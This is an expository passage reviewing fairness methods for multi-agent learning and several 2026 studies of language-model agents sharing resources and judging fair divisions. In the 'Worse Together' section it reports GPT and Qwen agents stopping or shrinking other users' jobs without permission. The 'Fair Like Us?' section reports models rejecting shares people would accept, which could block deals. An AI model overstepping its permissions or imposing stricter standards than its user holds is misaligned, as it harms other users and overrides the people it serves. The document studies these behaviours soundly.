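A sum of square roots of returns can't be regrouped this way, because the value of each apple depends on how many others the agent collects over the whole episode. One more apple adds 0.41 to the objective if the agent would otherwise finish with 1, but only 0.05 if it would otherwise finish with 100. A designer could adjust each reward according to what the agent has collected so far, but the same action in the same situation would then bring different rewards at different times. Standard learning guarantees assume that this doesn't happen.

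*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* avoids the problem by applying the alpha-fair function $U_\alpha$ to expected returns. All agents share the objective

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\Bigl[\sum_i U_\alpha\bigl(\nu + V_i(s_0)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $V_i(s_0)$ is agent $i$'s expected return from starting state $s_0$. The small constant $\nu$, set to 0.1 in the experiments, keeps the amounts positive.

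For a small change in policy, this objective behaves like a weighted sum. Each agent's weight is the slope of the alpha-fair curve at its current expected return. The team therefore judges a combination of actions $a$ in state $s$ by

$$A_F(s,a) = \sum_i \frac{A_i(s,a)}{(\nu + V_i(s_0))^\alpha},$$

where $A_i$ is how much better those actions are for agent $i$ than what it would otherwise expect. Suppose two agents expect returns of 10 and 40, and some action would give the first 1 more and the second 3 less. The sum of returns would fall by 2. At $\alpha = 1$ the weights are about 1/10 and 1/40, so the action scores 0.1 − 0.075, and the team learns to take it more often.

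Each round of learning has five steps.

1. The agents play with their current policies and record what happens.
2. For each agent, a separate neural network estimates the expected return, and the algorithm works out how good each action was for that agent.
3. The algorithm combines these estimates into $A_F$.
4. It puts the agents in a random order.
5. Each agent in turn improves its policy, taking into account the changes made by those before it. A limit on the size of each change keeps the weighted sum a good approximation.

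In an idealised version with exact calculations, the objective never falls, and any policies the process converges on are a Nash equilibrium of the game in which all agents share this objective. The proof requires positive, bounded rewards, and the method assumes the agents see the full state of the game. The equilibrium can still be worse than the best outcome, as happened with the drones when one stayed idle.

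Because the curve applies to expected returns, the objective also gives the same score to taking turns and to an early coin flip that favours one agent for the rest of the episode. It does penalise luck in the starting state, because it applies the curve before averaging over starting states.

### Apples and dirty water

The experiments use two video games in which agents collect apples. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and never grow back in an area where the agents have picked them all. It resembles the commons game, with damage that takes time to appear. In CleanUp, apples grow only if an agent cleans a polluted river, and it can't collect apples while cleaning.

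*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* tested $\alpha$ at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in episodes of 500 steps. In Harvest, the fair methods collected slightly more apples than the same algorithms trained on the sum of rewards, and shared them more equally, as measured by the Gini coefficient. A larger $\alpha$ mostly gave more equal results. In CleanUp, the gain in apples was minimal. An earlier method also maximises proportional fairness but lacks the convergence proof. It matched the better of the two new algorithms in Harvest and seemed to beat both in CleanUp.

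The published curves show how much scores varied over short stretches of training, not between repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The results give little reason to prefer the new method, but they suggest that a fair objective needn't reduce the number of apples.

Learning became unstable when $\alpha$ was above 1. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an agent that expects no apples has about 8,000 times the weight of one that expects 40. The whole team then learns mainly from the agent that expects the fewest apples, and if that agent explores badly, everyone's updates become erratic.

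### Envy and guilt

A designer can instead change what each agent wants. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a payoff in 1999 that subtracts one penalty for being behind others and another for being ahead:

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{a_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{b_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0).$$

Here $r_i$ is agent $i$'s own reward, $a_i$ measures something like envy, and $b_i$ something like guilt. Fehr and Schmidt argued that envy is usually stronger, though the evidence is mixed.

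Envy can make an agent give up some of its own reward to punish others. Suppose two agents have rewards of 2 and 6, and the poorer one has $a = 5$. Its payoff is 2 − 5 × 4 = −18. If it gives up 1 to reduce the other agent's reward by 2, the rewards become 1 and 4, and its payoff rises to −14, although both agents have less than before.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, applied this payoff to agents that learn over time. Rewards arrive at different moments, so comparing them step by step would make an agent envious every time another picked an apple. Instead, each agent compares running totals in which older rewards fade, $e_i^t = \gamma\lambda e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$, where $\lambda$ controls how fast they fade. Every agent can see all the totals.

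Their best settings were $a = 5$ and $b = 0.05$. The guilt penalty recurs at every step, so it adds up even though its coefficient, $b$, is small. If running totals fade by 2 percent a step, being one apple ahead of everyone else eventually reduces an agent's payoff by the value of about 2.5 apples.

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents that could fine each other. In CleanUp, guilt increased both cleaning and the number of apples the group collected, while envy didn't help. In Harvest, guilt helped a little and envy helped much more. Guilt works only if enough agents have it, but envy helped in Harvest even when only one of the five agents had it, because that agent fined the others for overharvesting.

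They attribute the results partly to timing. An agent that strips an area of apples may not see its rewards fall for hundreds of steps, so it has trouble learning that this was a mistake, whereas the guilt penalty and the fines arrive almost at once and are easier to learn from.

The payoff works less well when agents have unequal opportunities. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom serves five extra years whatever happens because of an earlier conviction. If both stay silent, the prisoner with the conviction serves 6 years and the other serves 1. If only the prisoner with the conviction confesses, they serve 5 and 3. Confessing saves that prisoner one year and narrows the gap from 5 years to 2. With an envy coefficient of $a$, confessing is therefore worth $1 + 3a$ instead of 1, so a payoff meant to encourage cooperation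 increases the incentive to confess.

Demir and colleagues mainly address this by comparing where each agent stands between its own worst and best results. When both prisoners stay silent, each is two-thirds of the way up its own scale, and a prisoner who confesses alone counts as ahead. They also hold agents with more influence to a higher standard, and give each agent local feedback instead of showing it everyone's rewards. They report that cooperation emerged faster in games with unequal agents, and that local feedback worked about as well as full information.

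Rescaling can hide disadvantage, though, because the algorithm takes each agent's best and worst results from that agent's own experience so far. An agent that has always been poor has a low best result, so it can count as doing well when it is only matching that result.

### Language models that crowd one server

Designers usually work with language models that are already trained, and influence them mainly by giving them instructions and information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested how well such agents spread themselves across two simulated servers.

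In the main test, nine agents each have one unfinished job and one last chance to submit it. Server A can process six jobs and server B two. A status report still lists A as broken, but the researchers show every agent a record of a job that A has just completed. The agents can't see each other's choices. Together they can complete at most eight jobs, for example if seven agents choose A and two choose B.

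Agents running on four of the five models sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A, leaving B idle, and completed about six jobs. Those running on the fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many requests to B and completed 4.9. Self-interest doesn't explain the crowding at A, because when everyone chooses A, an agent has a 6 in 9 chance of success there and would be certain to succeed at B. If the agents knew the capacities and each chose A with probability 0.81, they would be at a Nash equilibrium and complete 7.3 jobs on average. They would therefore have done better by pursuing their own payoffs more skilfully, unlike the agents in the commons game, who did badly because they pursued theirs.

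Identical agents with identical information tend to do the same thing, which is a problem when they share a resource. In one condition, the researchers gave each agent a number between 0 and 1 without saying what it was for.

| Model | Jobs completed with no number | Same number for the whole group | A different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
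| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

GPT-6.1 Sol tended to choose B when its number was high, so giving agents different numbers split them between A and B, while giving them all the same number moved them together. Claude Haiku's choices did not depend on its number until Ezaki and colleagues told agents with numbers below 0.22 to use B and the rest to use A. With that rule, Claude Haiku completed 7.46 jobs on average. Telling it how many agents were competing made no difference.

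Crowding onto A left jobs unfinished only because there were more jobs than A could handle and no time left to retry. With six jobs, or with a second round, all of them could finish. The agents also couldn't send each other messages, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could have agreed on how to divide the servers.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a coordinator, one agent that serves every user, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. The study tested five models on 77 scenarios in four settings. The table gives average results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order, when team members could send messages.

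| Shared resource | Measure of success | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight budget for AI computing jobs | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% and 32% | 30% and 12% |
| Machines that test code before a release | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% and 93% | 81% and 78% |
| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% and 74.2% | 70.5% and 65.3% |

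In the fourth setting, agents placed a group order or booking, and one user made a special request, such as paying more so that others could pay less. The coordinator honoured these requests about twice as often as the team did.

When agents shared a computing budget, larger teams did worse, partly because most of their members never acted. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually had a higher total than other episodes of the same scenario. Opus 5 also spread results more evenly than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models, as measured by Jain's index. This comparison leaves out episodes where nobody achieved anything, because the index is then zero divided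 by zero.

Messages didn't always help. Opus 5 teams at the clinic did better without them (81.0 percent, against 69.5 percent with them), perhaps because the teams could still read shared patient notes. For group orders, the special request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent hadn't read it before paying.

Conflicting interests only partly explain these results, which look like a price of anarchy. Unlike an agent in a team, a coordinator both serves everyone and reads every request in one place. Paliskara and colleagues greatly improved the teams while still giving each user a separate agent. At the clinic, clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator. With the computing budget, Claude teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator once they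 had a leader that had no jobs of its own and was told to rank jobs by value.

A cleaner test of self-interest would give separate agents the same information and change only whether each pursues its own user's goal or the group's. The totals also depend on the values researchers assigned to the jobs, and agents had to infer those values from users' messages. Claude models judged whether agents had permission to interfere, without a check against human judgments.

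### Do language models judge fairness as people do?

An agent that accepts or rejects a share on someone's behalf needs a standard of fairness. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same questions that 150 people had answered. Each question describes four pirates who have divided ten items. In one question, the respondent values the whole treasure at $236 and their own share at $73. That is more than a quarter, so the share is proportional, but the respondent could still value another pirate's share more.

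The models' answers matched the corresponding person's 55 to 67 percent of the time, and the more advanced models did no better than small ones. Agreement was highest for very large or very small shares, where people also agreed with each other.

The models were stricter than people. People rated their share acceptable 73 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model tested. Most models accepted envy-free allocations more often than people did, but they usually rejected allocations that met only a weaker standard, such as envy-freeness up to one good. People accepted those about half the time. With indivisible goods, an envy-free allocation may not exist, so an agent this strict could block a deal its user would accept.

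When told everyone's values, all the models took over 80 percent of the share swaps that would benefit both sides, while people took fewer than half. Some people also accepted swaps that helped another pirate but left them worse off, which most models never did. The three models whose reasoning the researchers examined mostly considered their own gain when offered a swap, but often applied a fairness standard when asked whether a share was acceptable.

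Training two models on the human answers mostly taught them to give the most common answer. The human respondents came mostly from the United States and Canada, and no one in the stories needed more or had earned more than anyone else. The study doesn't test how a model divides goods between other people, because every respondent judged only its own share.

### Fairness by negotiation

Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, had pairs of agents divide hospital resources among eight patients. One agent consulted documents about an ethical framework, such as Rawls's theory. The other had no framework or had instructions to favour certain demographic groups. The researchers ran 600 three-round debates using two older open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5.

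They conclude that fairness can emerge from debate, because the final joint allocation can meet standards that neither agent would have met alone. Their averages don't establish this, because they scored each agent's final proposal separately. With Rawlsian documents, the guided agent's proposal met 67 percent of the worst-off patient's needs on average after a debate with a neutral partner, and the partner's met 37 percent. With a biased partner, the figures were 59 and 6 percent. The guided agent's proposals scored higher than its partner's under all five frameworks with published scores, though slightly lower with a biased partner than with a neutral one. Comparing the joint allocation with what the guided agent would have chosen alone would be a more direct test.

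Agents also didn't reliably achieve the goal of their framework. Agents with utilitarian documents scored 5.17 on expected survival, the utilitarian measure, while agents whose documents prioritized disadvantaged patients scored 5.54.

The measure of patients' utility is also crude. A need counts as met if the patient gets any amount of the resource, so one hour of nursing counts as much as twenty. Chaki and colleagues attribute the failure to reach a perfectly fair result to Arrow's theorem. But that theorem concerns rankings that can't be compared between people, and they compare patients by a number, the share of needs met. The frameworks disagree because they use different welfare functions, as in the earlier triage example.
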